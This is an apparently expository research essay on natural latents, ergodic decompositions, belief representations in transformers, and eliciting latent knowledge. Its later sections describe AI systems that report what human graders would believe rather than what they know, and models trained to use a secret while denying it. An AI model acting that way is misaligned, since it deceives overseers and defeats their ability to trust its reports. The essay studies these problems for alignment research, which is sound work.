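Suppose a dealer picks a suit at random and then deals one random card of that suit from each of two packs. Alice's latent variable is the suit. Bob believes the dealer draws the first card at random from a whole pack and then picks a random card of the same suit from the other pack, so his latent variable is the first card. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two cards.

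A latent variable *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once we know its value. It is *redundant* if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. The suit meets both conditions, so it is a natural latent. The first card mediates but isn't redundant, because the second card leaves 13 possibilities for it.

The main theorem is that any variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂ determines every variable that is redundant over them. We can therefore work out the suit from any latent variable Bob uses that mediates between the cards. If some value of it left both hearts and spades possible, then the dealer could deal a heart and a spade together, which never happens, because the cards are independent given that value. In general, a redundant variable is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Given the mediator, it is therefore independent of itself, and so constant.

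Alice has this guarantee only if her variable is redundant, because Bob could always use X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable. Each of them mediates trivially, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. If both agents use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other.

The theorem also tolerates errors. If Λ mediates approximately and Λ′ is approximately redundant, then

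H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂),

where the left-hand side is the uncertainty about Λ′, in bits, that remains once we know Λ. Suppose we flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and let Λ′ be whether most of the first batch were heads. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this on average. The bias mediates exactly, so it determines the answer to within 0.058 bits.

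An AI can easily meet the condition on Bob. If it observes X₁, stores something in memory and then predicts X₂ as well as X₁ allows, its memory mediates between X₁ and X₂. The memory must therefore determine every redundant variable, including any human concept that is redundant over X₁ and X₂.

However, a complete recording of X₁ would also do so. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but the translation could be extremely complicated, and the theorem doesn't help us find it. We learn more if the AI's variable is also redundant, because it then can't contain much besides what the two observables share.

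### Agents who almost agree

Alice and Bob have to make the same predictions, and approximate agreement may not be enough. Wentworth's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample. X₁ is a message of one million random bits sent down a line, and X₂ is what comes out. If the line works, X₂ is a copy of X₁. If it is broken, X₂ is a million unrelated random bits. Alice assigns a probability of 1/2⁵⁰ to the line being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

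Alice's natural latent is the million-bit message. Bob's is empty, because he thinks the two ends are almost certainly independent. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction.

Fifty bits is a large disagreement, equivalent to odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1. One commenter on the post doubts that the result is undesirable, because a short paper with a decisive experiment can also change how scientists divide up a system. Another suggests that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent variable for each hypothesis and assign each hypothesis a probability.

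The ergodic decomposition does that. If people send many messages down the line, Alice and Bob both have two components, one for a working line and one for a broken one, and they disagree only about the weights. After the first transmission, they can almost certainly tell which component they are in. But the component describes the line, not the message, which is new each time.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also offers a partial fix. If both agents construct their latents by resampling, they still disagree about how likely each latent value is, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the observables. The post later proves a general bound of this kind, which gets weaker as the number of variables grows.

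### Removing the noise

A thousand flips can't determine a coin's exact bias, so Wentworth and Lorell have also used a weaker condition. A *stochastic* natural latent still has to mediate between the observables, but each observable no longer has to determine its value. It's enough that once you know either observable, the other adds almost no information about the latent. A latent that meets the original condition is called *deterministic*.

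The weaker condition allows the latent to include noise. Alice could define her latent variable as the suit together with a private coin flip. Neither card carries any information about the flip, so the new variable is a stochastic natural latent, but Bob has no reason to include the flip in his model. We would therefore prefer a deterministic latent for identification.

In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell claimed in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that whenever a stochastic natural latent approximately exists, so does a deterministic one. Their proof relied on the resampling theorem that Gillen and Harwood refuted. In August 2026, Lorell proved the result with the help of AI models, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof. It shows that the best deterministic latent has at most 1,771 times the total error of any stochastic one, where total error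 is the sum of the errors on the three conditions. Others soon reduced this factor to 96, and it can't be less than about 1.9.

With a factor of 96, the guarantee is useful only for very accurate latents. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a deterministic one is guaranteed to exist with a total error below 0.96 bits, which is nearly as much information as the answer to a yes/no question.

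### Natural latents and ergodic components

We can compare the two definitions by letting X₁ be the entire past of a stationary process and X₂ its entire future.

The ergodic component is redundant, because any infinite stretch of data has the same block frequencies. The theorem therefore implies that every variable that mediates between the past and the future determines the component, whichever agent uses that variable. The same is true of the tail component when there are finitely many possible outcomes, because the past and future tails then agree.

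But the component usually doesn't mediate between the past and the future. In *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts*, Crutchfield (2025) considers a mixture of two sources. One always prints a 1 after a 0, and prints 0 or 1 with equal probability after a 1. The other does the same with 0 and 1 swapped. If each source has probability 1/2, the past and the future share 1.25 bits. One of these bits is the component. The other 0.25 bits come from the dependence between neighbouring symbols, which remains after we learn the component.

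If we add the latest symbol to the latent variable, the variable mediates exactly but is no longer redundant, because someone who sees only the future still has 0.67 bits of uncertainty about that symbol on average. No variable meets both conditions exactly for this source.

| Source and latent variable | Largest uncertainty left by seeing only the past or only the future (bits) | Information that past and future still share, given the variable (bits) |
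|---|---|---|
| Coin of unknown bias: the bias | 0 | 0 |
| Mirror-image pair: the component | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mirror-image pair: the component and latest symbol | 0.67 | 0 |
| Alternating source: the ergodic component | 0 | 1 |
| Alternating source: the phase | 0 | 0 |

For exchangeable observations, such as the flips of a coin of unknown bias, the ergodic component (here, the bias) is an exact natural latent. By de Finetti's theorem, the flips are independent given the bias, and either the past or the future flips alone are enough to determine it.

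With finite batches, the match is close but not perfect. Two batches of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits, and the bias accounts for all of them, but someone who has seen one batch still learns about half a bit more about the bias from the other. This error stays about the same size with longer batches, because doubling the number of flips always adds about half a bit. It does become a smaller fraction of the shared information, which is about 8.9 bits for two batches of a million flips.

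For other processes, we can improve mediation by leaving a gap between X₁ and X₂. If we skip ten symbols of the mirror-image mixture, the 0.25 bits fall to less than a millionth of a bit. In general, a gap works if the component is mixing. It doesn't work for the alternating source, because the phase connects the past to the future across any gap. For that source, we need the tail component.

Natural latents can also describe temporary structure. Wentworth and Lorell consider a Markov chain in which part of the state almost certainly stays the same for T steps while the rest is scrambled. The part that stays the same is then an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last. In the house with two rooms on each floor, the cat's floor is such a latent over ten minutes. Knowing the cat's position at the end leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about which floor it started on,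 and given that floor, its first and last positions are almost independent.

### A sigma-field has no labels

Even if an AI and a human share the same invariant sigma-field, we still have to decide which part of it is the concept we want.

Many different variables can generate the same sigma-field, such as a coin's bias, the square of its bias and the odds of heads. If ten lasting yes/no facts distinguish the components, there are 1,024 components and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets of them, each of which corresponds to a different yes/no question. Without any other restriction, we would need 1,024 labelled examples, one for each component, to specify a single question. The sigma-field doesn't contain the list of ten facts, but if we already had that list, four well-chosen examples would be enough to find the right fact.

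Psychologists face a similar problem when they explain test scores with a few hidden factors, such as verbal and mathematical ability. We can replace those two factors with their sum and their difference, and the predictions stay the same. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, shows that even when we know the number of factors and rule out such substitutions, the factors' values remain indefinite. An infinite record does determine the ergodic component, but we can still describe that component with different sets of variables that predict equally well.

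Symmetry can also hide a mistake. Suppose Alice calls the source with no double 0s "summer" and the one with no double 1s "winter". Bob's sensor records her 0s as 1s and her 1s as 0s. Swapping the symbols leaves the mixture unchanged, so Alice and Bob could have identical models, but the component in Bob's model that looks like summer to Alice is really winter. Unlabelled data would never reveal the mistake, but a single labelled example would. De Blanc avoids the problem by assuming that the old and new models use the same sensor signals and actions.

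Labels are also needed to connect different instances of a concept. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* starts with the observation that redness may be a natural latent over the parts of a marker and also over the parts of a car, and the question of why the two are the same concept. The post proves a theorem about mixtures but leaves its application to this question for later.

We can be more optimistic if people's concepts come from a short list. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have almost entirely worked out the possible meanings before they hear the word. This suggests that people do have such a list. If natural latents over many small parts of the world supplied it, a few labels could be enough to identify which latent matches each concept. The invariant sigma-field seems less likely to supply such a list,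 because it puts everything that lasts into one variable.

### Is a dog redundant?

Many ordinary concepts don't seem to be redundant. We can learn almost nothing from a single atom about whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. A cell with the animal's DNA would be enough to tell, but not everything has a part like that. A tiny machine's arms might each take up the same positions when it is digging as when it is travelling, so we would have to see how the arms are positioned relative to one another to know which it is doing.

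One reply is that the information repeats over time. If X₁ and X₂ are two video clips of the same animal, each clip shows how the parts fit together and reveals that the animal is a dog. "This is a dog" is then redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because the clips also share the animal's breed, its colour and perhaps a limp. In the translation theorem, though, only the AI's variable has to mediate, so whatever the AI uses to explain the similarities between the clips must determine that the animal is a dog.

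I think this reply works for animals and other objects that keep their character for a while. But it requires somebody to film the same animal twice, so they must already be able to keep track of it. For the machine, both clips must also come from the same period of digging or travelling.

The exact ergodic version still leaves out individual dogs, just as it left out individual oaks. If the data were an endless film of a town, the ergodic component could include only how dogs in general look and behave.

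### Which concepts could it locate?

The ergodic and tail components are best suited to facts that we could learn from any long enough part of the record. Dębowski (2011), in *Excess entropy in natural language*, models human texts as repeated descriptions of such facts, which a reader can infer regardless of where they start reading. Some are permanent, like mathematical and physical constants, while others belong to a slowly changing heritage, like grammar, geography or the plots of novels. Only the permanent facts certainly belong in the component, and for the rest we again have to choose a timescale.

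There may be very many of these facts. In Dębowski's model, a text of n characters describes about n^β independent facts, where β is between 0 and 1. Extrapolating from an old experiment on guessing the next letter suggests that β is about 1/2, in which case a million characters would describe roughly a thousand facts. By comparison, if a source has k hidden states, one part of its text can never share more than log₂ k bits with the next. The component of a text in Dębowski's model would be an endless list of facts, and we would still have to find the one we wanted.

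Most goals are also about things that can change. The chemistry of carbon is permanent, so the component could help us find in an AI's model the rules that diamonds obey. But an agent that makes diamonds is trying to change the amount of diamond in the world, and that amount varies from day to day, so no invariant event can record it.

To find the amount of diamond, we need a variable that lasts long enough to appear in several observations but can still change. A diamond in a drawer is a good candidate for a natural latent over a week of observations, and so is a recession over a few months of economic data. We have to choose the observations and the interval, and then use labelled examples to pick out the concept.

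## Do trained models represent the component they are in?

Labelled examples can pick out a concept only if the model already represents it. Language models are a natural place to look for such representations, because their training data are a mixture. Each document has its own author, topic and language, and a model has to infer these from the beginning of the document to predict the rest well. If we treat each document as one run of a process, its author, topic and language identify the component it is in.

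The machine that is either a two-state Markov chain or a fair coin shows how much this inference improves prediction. A network learns by adjusting its parameters, or *weights*, to reduce its *loss*, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each symbol that came next. For the machine's first symbol, the lowest possible loss is 0.97 bits. A predictor that uses only the latest symbol can reach 0.93 bits, and one that also knows the source can reach 0.83. If a network never infers the source, its loss therefore stays about 0.1 bits per symbol higher than it could be, however long the sequence gets.

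### Learning from the context

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow et al., 2025) derives this ability, called *in-context learning*, from the training objective. At each position, the average loss can't be lower than the entropy of the next symbol given the symbols so far, and a network reaches this minimum only if its probabilities match those of the training distribution. For a stationary process, this entropy never rises as the context gets longer, and for a mixture it falls as the context reveals the component. Any network that reaches the minimum, whatever its architecture, must therefore predict like an observer who is learning which component the sequence comes from.

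They tested this on *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models. For each training sequence, they picked one of N coins with evenly spaced biases and showed the network about 100 flips. When N is large, theory predicts that the loss after n flips is about 0.72/n bits higher than it would be for someone who knows the bias, so doubling the number of flips halves the excess. The trained networks' loss followed this curve.

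They also matched a less obvious prediction, that the average loss on a fair coin rises after the first flip and then falls as more flips arrive. Before the first flip, the best prediction is 1/2, which gives a loss of 1 bit. After one flip, an observer who has seen many biased coins gives probability 2/3 to a repeat, which raises the average loss on a fair coin to 1.085 bits.

In another experiment, each sequence repeated one name among filler words. The name was Mr. Wonka in half the sequences and Mr. Dursley in the other half. A trained transformer's predictions were uncertain for the first mention of the name but confident for later ones. A recurrent network's predictions followed the same pattern, although it reads one symbol at a time and can't use the same mechanism as a transformer. The two networks had almost the same loss, so we can't tell from the loss how a network stores what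 it has inferred. With coins, for example, a network could store a probability for each possible bias or just count heads and tails.

### Recognizing a source or counting

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the internals of small transformers trained on a mixture of K ten-state Markov chains. The component of a sequence is the chain that produced it. To predict the next symbol, a network can identify the chain and use its stored transition probabilities, or it can count how often each symbol has followed the current one. Identifying the chain takes less data but works only for chains the network has memorized.

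With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks learned to recognize them. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector, and the second averages these vectors over the sequence:

φₙ = (1/n) · [λ(s₀, s₁) + λ(s₁, s₂) + … + λ(sₙ₋₁, sₙ)],

where λ is the function that the first layer has learned. This is a time average of the kind in Birkhoff's theorem, so for a long sequence it depends only on the component. During training, the information in φₙ about the chain's identity grew towards its maximum of log₂ K bits. When the researchers replaced the φₙ of a sequence from one chain with that of a sequence from another, the network predicted according to the second chain. So these networks represent the component and use it.

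With more chains, the networks learned to count instead. If K was below roughly 7,000, a figure extrapolated from training times, they switched to recognition after enough further training. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) points out that both strategies are Bayesian. Recognition corresponds to a prior over a finite list of chains, and counting to a continuous prior over all chains.

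The boundary at 94 depends on which mechanism a network happens to learn first. Slowing the learning of the counting mechanism roughly doubled the boundary. Among 64 networks trained at K = 94 that differed only in their random starting points, some learned to count and others learned to recognize. The process determines which components exist, but apparently not whether a network will have an internal variable for them.

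Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, separated the component from the latest symbol. They trained transformers on mixtures of three loaded dice or three Markov chains and studied the *activations*, the numbers that a network computes as it processes an input. In most layers, these were close to a sum:

activations ≈ average + w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + (vector for the latest symbol).

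Each θ is a fixed vector for one source, and the weights w closely tracked the correct probabilities of the three sources given the sequence so far. In the last layers of the Markov-chain network, the source and the latest symbol no longer contributed separately. We might expect this because the next symbol depends on both.

When the researchers set the weights to values they chose, the network's predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of sources. For Markov chains, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that mixture fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When they shuffled which vector belonged to which source, the divergence fell only to between 0.14 and 0.20.

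The method failed when the hidden variable was a string of 20 balanced brackets, scattered one at a time through random symbols. The network stored the exact brackets it had seen so far instead of a compact summary. Such a string isn't lasting structure in our sense, because the text doesn't keep providing information about it.

### Which source, or which state?

A component stays fixed throughout a sequence, but most work on beliefs inside transformers concerns hidden states that change. For the economy that is either good or bad, the component gives the probability that the state carries over to the next period, say 0.9, and the probability that the data report it correctly, say 0.8. An observer who starts at 50% gives a bad economy probability 0.8 after one bad report. This fades to 0.74 by the next period, and a good report then lowers it to 0.42. In general, after seeing a symbol x,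 the observer updates by the rule

new belief in state j ∝ Σᵢ (old belief in state i) · P(x, then state j | state i).

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers track such beliefs in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a transformer on a source with three hidden states. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. They then fitted a *linear probe*, a linear regression that predicts the belief from the activations, and its predictions reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the predictions collapsed to a point. The network therefore represented the hidden state, but the source has only one component, so the experiment could not test whether a network represents the component it is in.

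The second source repeatedly outputs two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31). So the network kept information that is useful only for predicting later symbols. Part of the correct belief concerns the source's position in its three-bit cycle, which the tail sigma-field includes but the invariant sigma-field does not.

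Later work suggests that networks also divide their beliefs into parts. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes into a single symbol. A joint belief about all five would need 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need ten. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations. Even when added noise made separate beliefs less accurate than a joint one, the network began with about ten dimensions and added more later. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) recovered separate beliefs about two processes that influence each other, with an R² of at least 0.992.

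A network that divides its beliefs this way could supply the short list of candidate concepts that a sigma-field lacks. But the variables in these experiments changed over time, so we don't know whether a network would also divide a component, which stays fixed, into separate facts.

### Evidence from large language models

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies six open language models with up to about nine billion parameters, rather than toy networks. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov sources, most of them newly designed. The models had to infer both the source and its current state. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off, presumably because they had identified the source as well as they could.

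The probes tested only the second inference. The researchers fitted a separate probe to each sequence, using letters after the 15,000th, so the source never varied within its data. The best probes had an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the source and model. Moving the activations towards a chosen belief shifted the next-letter predictions towards those the belief implies, but inserting a random belief did not.

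But a high R² can be misleading because the activations have thousands of dimensions and the belief has only a few. For most of the sources, probes did surprisingly well even on activations from sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before it. The largest model typically predicted about as well as a method that remembers only the last three to five letters. The researchers also chose sources that the models could predict well, and leave open whether the extra information in the beliefs affects predictions beyond the next letter.

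The closest evidence about a component comes from Yan and colleagues. They gave an instruction-tuned, eight-billion-parameter Llama model up to 128 statements by one of three invented personas. A persona stays fixed throughout a prompt, as a component does. As the statements accumulated, the weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95. But they had no correct posterior to compare these weights with, and they didn't test whether changing the weights would change what the model wrote. *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025) reviews earlier work that found explicit task representations for word associations, but sometimes found none for inferring mathematical functions.

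Results are weaker for text that looks natural. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text with a hidden variable that switches among eight states. The best probe had an R² of 0.49 and identified the state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained language model for groups of features that might encode beliefs. Only one group predicted the next token better than its best single feature and also affected the output when altered.

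Because researchers choose the variable before running a probe, a successful probe shows only that the activations encode that variable, not that a large model organizes its concepts around it. Showing the latter would require a search that recovers components without specifying them in advance, and such searches have found little so far.

### Texts that never run out of facts

Natural language may also differ from these toy sources by being *strongly non-ergodic*. Dębowski (2017), in *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?*, considers a book chosen at random from a library. If "bijection" is common, the book is probably about mathematics, and if "fossil" is common, it is probably about palaeontology. Text isn't ergodic because the long-run frequencies of such words vary from book to book. Dębowski calls a source strongly non-ergodic if specifying its component takes an endless list of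 independent yes/no facts, as in the earlier model of texts that keep describing the same facts.

In Dębowski's simplest example, each statement names a fact by number and gives its value, such as "fact 17 is true". The source chooses each value once, at random, so statements about the same fact always agree. If the probability of mentioning fact k is proportional to 1/k², a million statements cover about 1,400 different facts, and four million cover about twice as many. The coin of unknown bias is also strongly non-ergodic, but the number of facts a reader can infer from its flips grows far more slowly.

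Dębowski (2021) argues in *A Refutation of Finite-State Language Models through Zipf's Law for Factual Knowledge* that real text resembles the endless list of facts. No source with finitely many hidden states can supply facts at the rate this would require, so a network could pass every experiment with a three-state source and still represent the facts in natural text quite differently. Dębowski proves that the number of facts in a text can't be much larger than its number of distinct word-like strings, and finds that the number of these strings grows roughly as a power of text length in Shakespeare's plays. This evidence is indirect, because it allows for a great many facts without showing that the text contains them.

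The facts also don't have to be permanent. Dębowski (2023) notes in *Multiperiodic Processes* that if each fact changes slowly enough, the text can still convey facts at a similar rate, but the source is mixing, so neither sigma-field contains the facts. Dębowski also constructs a source with infinitely many permanent settings. The invariant sigma-field doesn't contain these settings because, like the phase of the alternating source, they change when we shift time.

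For a language model, the answer also depends on what we count as one run. The capital of France is the same in nearly every document, so a model can store it in its weights and doesn't need to infer it from the context. This fact would belong to the component only if we treated all the documents together as a single run from one of many possible worlds. Experiments that vary the context can find what distinguishes one document from another, such as its author or topic, but they can miss facts that all documents share.

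### Coordinates from information that fades

In all these experiments, the researchers had to know the hidden variable before looking for it. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove that, under strong assumptions, a network trained with LeJEPA recovers the world's latent variables without being told what they are. LeJEPA trains the network to give similar internal descriptions, or *embeddings*, to related observations, such as successive frames of a video. It also requires the embeddings to have a standard Gaussian distribution, which stops the network from giving every observation the same embedding.

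The theorem assumes that the latent variables are independent and Gaussian, and that each changes by the rule

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. The network sees only some unknown and possibly very complicated function of these variables. If training succeeds perfectly, and the embedding has as many dimensions as there are latent variables, then the embedding is a rotation or reflection of those variables.

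The proof uses the eigenvalues of the transfer operator, which we also used for the cat. The operator's eigenfunctions for this process are polynomials, and those of degree d have eigenvalue ρ^d. If ρ is 0.9, a linear function of the latent variables has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, while a quadratic eigenfunction has 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes successive embeddings less similar, which training penalizes. The paper also proves that, among worlds with independent latent variables, stationary dynamics and additive noise, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee.

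This world is mixing, so it has only one component. The theorem recovers the current state, and its extra assumptions provide coordinates, which a sigma-field lacks. They can do so only because information about the state fades over time. If ρ were 1, the latent variables and every function of them would stay constant, so training would not favor the true variables over any distortion of them. Even at ρ = 0.999, the penalty for using a quadratic function is only 0.001.

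It also matters that the latent variables share the same ρ. Suppose one has ρ = 0.9 and another, faster one has ρ = 0.7, and we require only that the embedding's two coordinates be uncorrelated and have variance 1. The best embedding then consists of the slower variable and a quadratic function of it, and omits the faster variable, because the quadratic function has a correlation of 0.81, which is higher than 0.7.

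A rotation can still mix concepts, such as a room's temperature and the amount of diamond in it. *DSReg* (2026) adapts the method to recover individual variables. Labelled examples could also resolve the ambiguity. The amount of diamond is a linear function of the embedding, so with ten latent variables, ten suitable examples would be enough. But many concepts, such as whether a vase is broken, are yes/no variables, which can't be Gaussian.

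## Does it help to elicit what a model knows?

A network can represent something and still leave it out of its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that operates a vault containing a diamond. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes the video so far from the vault's camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

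Some of those actions protect the diamond. Others let a thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so the camera's view looks just as good. If the predictor accounts for the picture in its forecast, then in some sense it has the information that the diamond will be gone, and we would like to extract that information.

To do that, we could train a *reporter*, an extra output of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions like "is the diamond still there?" But we can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two different kinds of reporter do equally well on those. A *direct translator* puts the information in the predictor's internal state into our terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two disagree only when the person would be wrong, and those are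 the cases where we need the reporter's help.

Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people label 1,000 videos and a picture fools them in ten of them, a direct translator matches 990 of their labels, while a human simulator matches all 1,000.

### The state of the problem

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that it paid out $274,000, but also describes counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers differ between worlds that look the same on camera. A human simulator could earn this reward by using details of the predictor's state as random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider.

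In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that training a system on graded answers may not make it honest. They call a system honest if it gives the answer that its own model of the world makes most probable. If the graders make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method does not favor any of the systems that perform equally well, it may produce one that simulates the graders. If the graders make mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable system will simulate the graders.

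The theorem covers training that depends only on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that use the system's internals. It also assumes that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so it doesn't address the problem of translating between different ones.

Experiments on ordinary questions are more encouraging. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief from many of its responses, then checks how much of that belief a single stated probability captures. It found that, for the best models, the single answer gives over 90% of the predictive performance. But both measurements come from the model's outputs, so a consistent human simulator could also pass this test.

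In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. They extracted the secret most effectively by writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model finish it. In this study, the researchers knew the secret and could check the result.

Other researchers try to avoid relying on a reporter trained only on human judgments. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model on evaluations of varying quality, then asks it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging. Yoshua Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* proposes a system in which a sentence in ordinary language defines each latent variable. Both methods still rely on the model interpreting "ideal evaluator" or the defining sentences as we do in cases we can't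 check.

### The case for using persistent structure

Human labels can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, so a target that doesn't depend on labels would help. The invariant and tail sigma-fields are such targets, since we define them from a process alone.

A fact that leaves many lasting traces is also hard to confuse with a fact about one camera. For example, a theft changes the weight on the pedestal, the reflections of a laser and perhaps the thief's bank balance. If eleven instruments each give the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently, a majority will be wrong at the same time only about three times in 10,000.

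Wentworth makes a similar case in *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK*. A tiny flaw in the diamond shows up in many frames of the video, so it is part of the information the frames share. If the thief's picture lacks the flaw, the real diamond and the one in the picture are separate abstractions. The frames also share a rule about motion, because an object's position in two successive frames helps predict its position in the next. We might use such rules to work out what happens behind the picture, even if the predictor never does.

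However, the calculation with eleven instruments assumed that their errors were independent. A search for actions that look good will favour any that produce falsely good readings on all the instruments at once.

### What lasts in the vault

Suppose a thief takes the diamond with probability 0.001 each day, and nobody brings it back. The thief is equally likely to leave the pedestal bare or to put up a perfect picture of the diamond that stays forever.

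"The diamond is there on day 100", like "the oak is alive today", is neither an invariant event nor, in general, a tail event. Once the pedestal has been bare for a year, the camera shows the same thing whether the theft happened on day 99 or day 101. If the camera kept a permanent log of the date of the theft, the event would be a tail event.

The diamond's eventual fate doesn't help, because it is the same in almost every history. The probability that the diamond is still there after 10,000 days is about 1 in 22,000, and it approaches zero as the number of days grows.

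The camera's record still has two components, each with probability 1/2. In one, the camera shows a bare pedestal from some day onwards, and in the other it shows a diamond forever. These are also the two things a person watching the camera could end up believing. The diamond is gone in both components, so the decomposition recovers the person's eventual belief but gives no information about the diamond.

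### Observations that coincide

We can give the method an easier task by making the truth permanent. Suppose the diamond is safe forever with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 a thief replaced it with a perfect picture before the camera was switched on. Let Q be the law of the camera's record when the diamond is safe. Because the picture is perfect, Q is also the law of the record when the diamond is gone. The overall law is

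0.9 Q + 0.1 Q = Q.

Every decomposition of the record starts from Q, and Q would be the same if the two probabilities were swapped or if there were no thieves. So no decomposition, however fine, can recover the two cases. As we saw earlier, a coarse record can merge components, and here it merges the two we most need to tell apart. Even someone who had watched the entire infinite video would give the diamond a 0.9 chance of being there.

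The result changes if the picture is even slightly imperfect. Suppose a real diamond glints in 30% of frames and the picture in 31%, independently from frame to frame. The long-run frequencies differ, so the record has two components. Each frame provides about 0.00034 bits of evidence, so at 24 frames per second, about 20 minutes of video would typically favour the right component by 1,000 to 1. We would still need to know which frequency belongs to a real diamond.

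### Looking inside the predictor

The predictor can use information that isn't in the later video. *Some hacky ELK ideas* points out that the readings after a theft can be identical to normal ones, even when earlier readings led the predictor to expect tampering. For example, the camera might have recorded a suspicious van outside the vault on the first day. The predictor's memory could retain a trace of the van even if the later video doesn't. We might therefore be able to distinguish a safe diamond from a stolen one by decomposing the predictor's activations instead of the video.

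Elicitation works only if the predictor's inputs differ between the two worlds. A network calculates its activations from its inputs, so if the video and the planned actions are the same in both worlds, the activations are too. Nobody can then elicit where the diamond is, because the activations don't distinguish one world from the other.

The result also depends on how the predictor works. An efficient predictor might calculate only what the camera will show and, as *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* notes, never model what is happening off-screen. Another predictor could make identical predictions while keeping track of the diamond. Only the second predictor's activations would have a component for a stolen diamond.

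The tail of a predictor's activations also depends on how much the predictor remembers. A predictor that stores all its inputs is like the logbook of coin flips, so its tail contains the whole history, including the van and every passing pigeon. If it stores only the last hour, the tail no longer includes the van.

This dependence is partly what we want for elicitation, since we are asking what a particular model knows. But we would be relying on how one network happens to store information, so we could no longer justify the answer by saying that the vault determines the structure.

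We would also have to pick the diamond out of everything else the predictor remembers. Wentworth suggests repeatedly redrawing parts of the video, some more often than others. If we redraw the diamond's pixels more often than other pixels, information about the diamond should fade faster than information about the walls. Wentworth had not worked out the mathematics when he wrote the post.

### A belief can last as long as the truth

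Suppose we find a short list of lasting variables in the predictor's activations. One is whether the diamond is there, and another is whether a person watching the video would believe it is.

In our vault, the camera always shows the diamond while it is there, so the belief lasts at least as long as the truth. After half of the thefts, the belief lasts forever. If we keep only the variables that last longer than some cut-off, we can't keep the truth and exclude the belief. Looking for repeated information doesn't help either, because once the picture is up, every frame shows what the person will believe without showing where the diamond is.

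Models seem to represent what people believe separately from what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared false statements that people in a past era believed with false statements they didn't believe. The direction in a model's activations that separates these two groups was almost perpendicular to the direction that separates true statements from false ones.

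EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes models that answer as accurately as they can when a prompt begins with "Alice:" and use a consistent but unreliable method when it begins with "Bob:". The name is part of the context and stays the same throughout the prompt, so Bob's method of error is as permanent as the right answer.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reviews work in which researchers fitted probes to contexts where a fine-tuned model answered truthfully. In those contexts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the data can't show which one a probe has found. When the model answered untruthfully, probes on its middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output.

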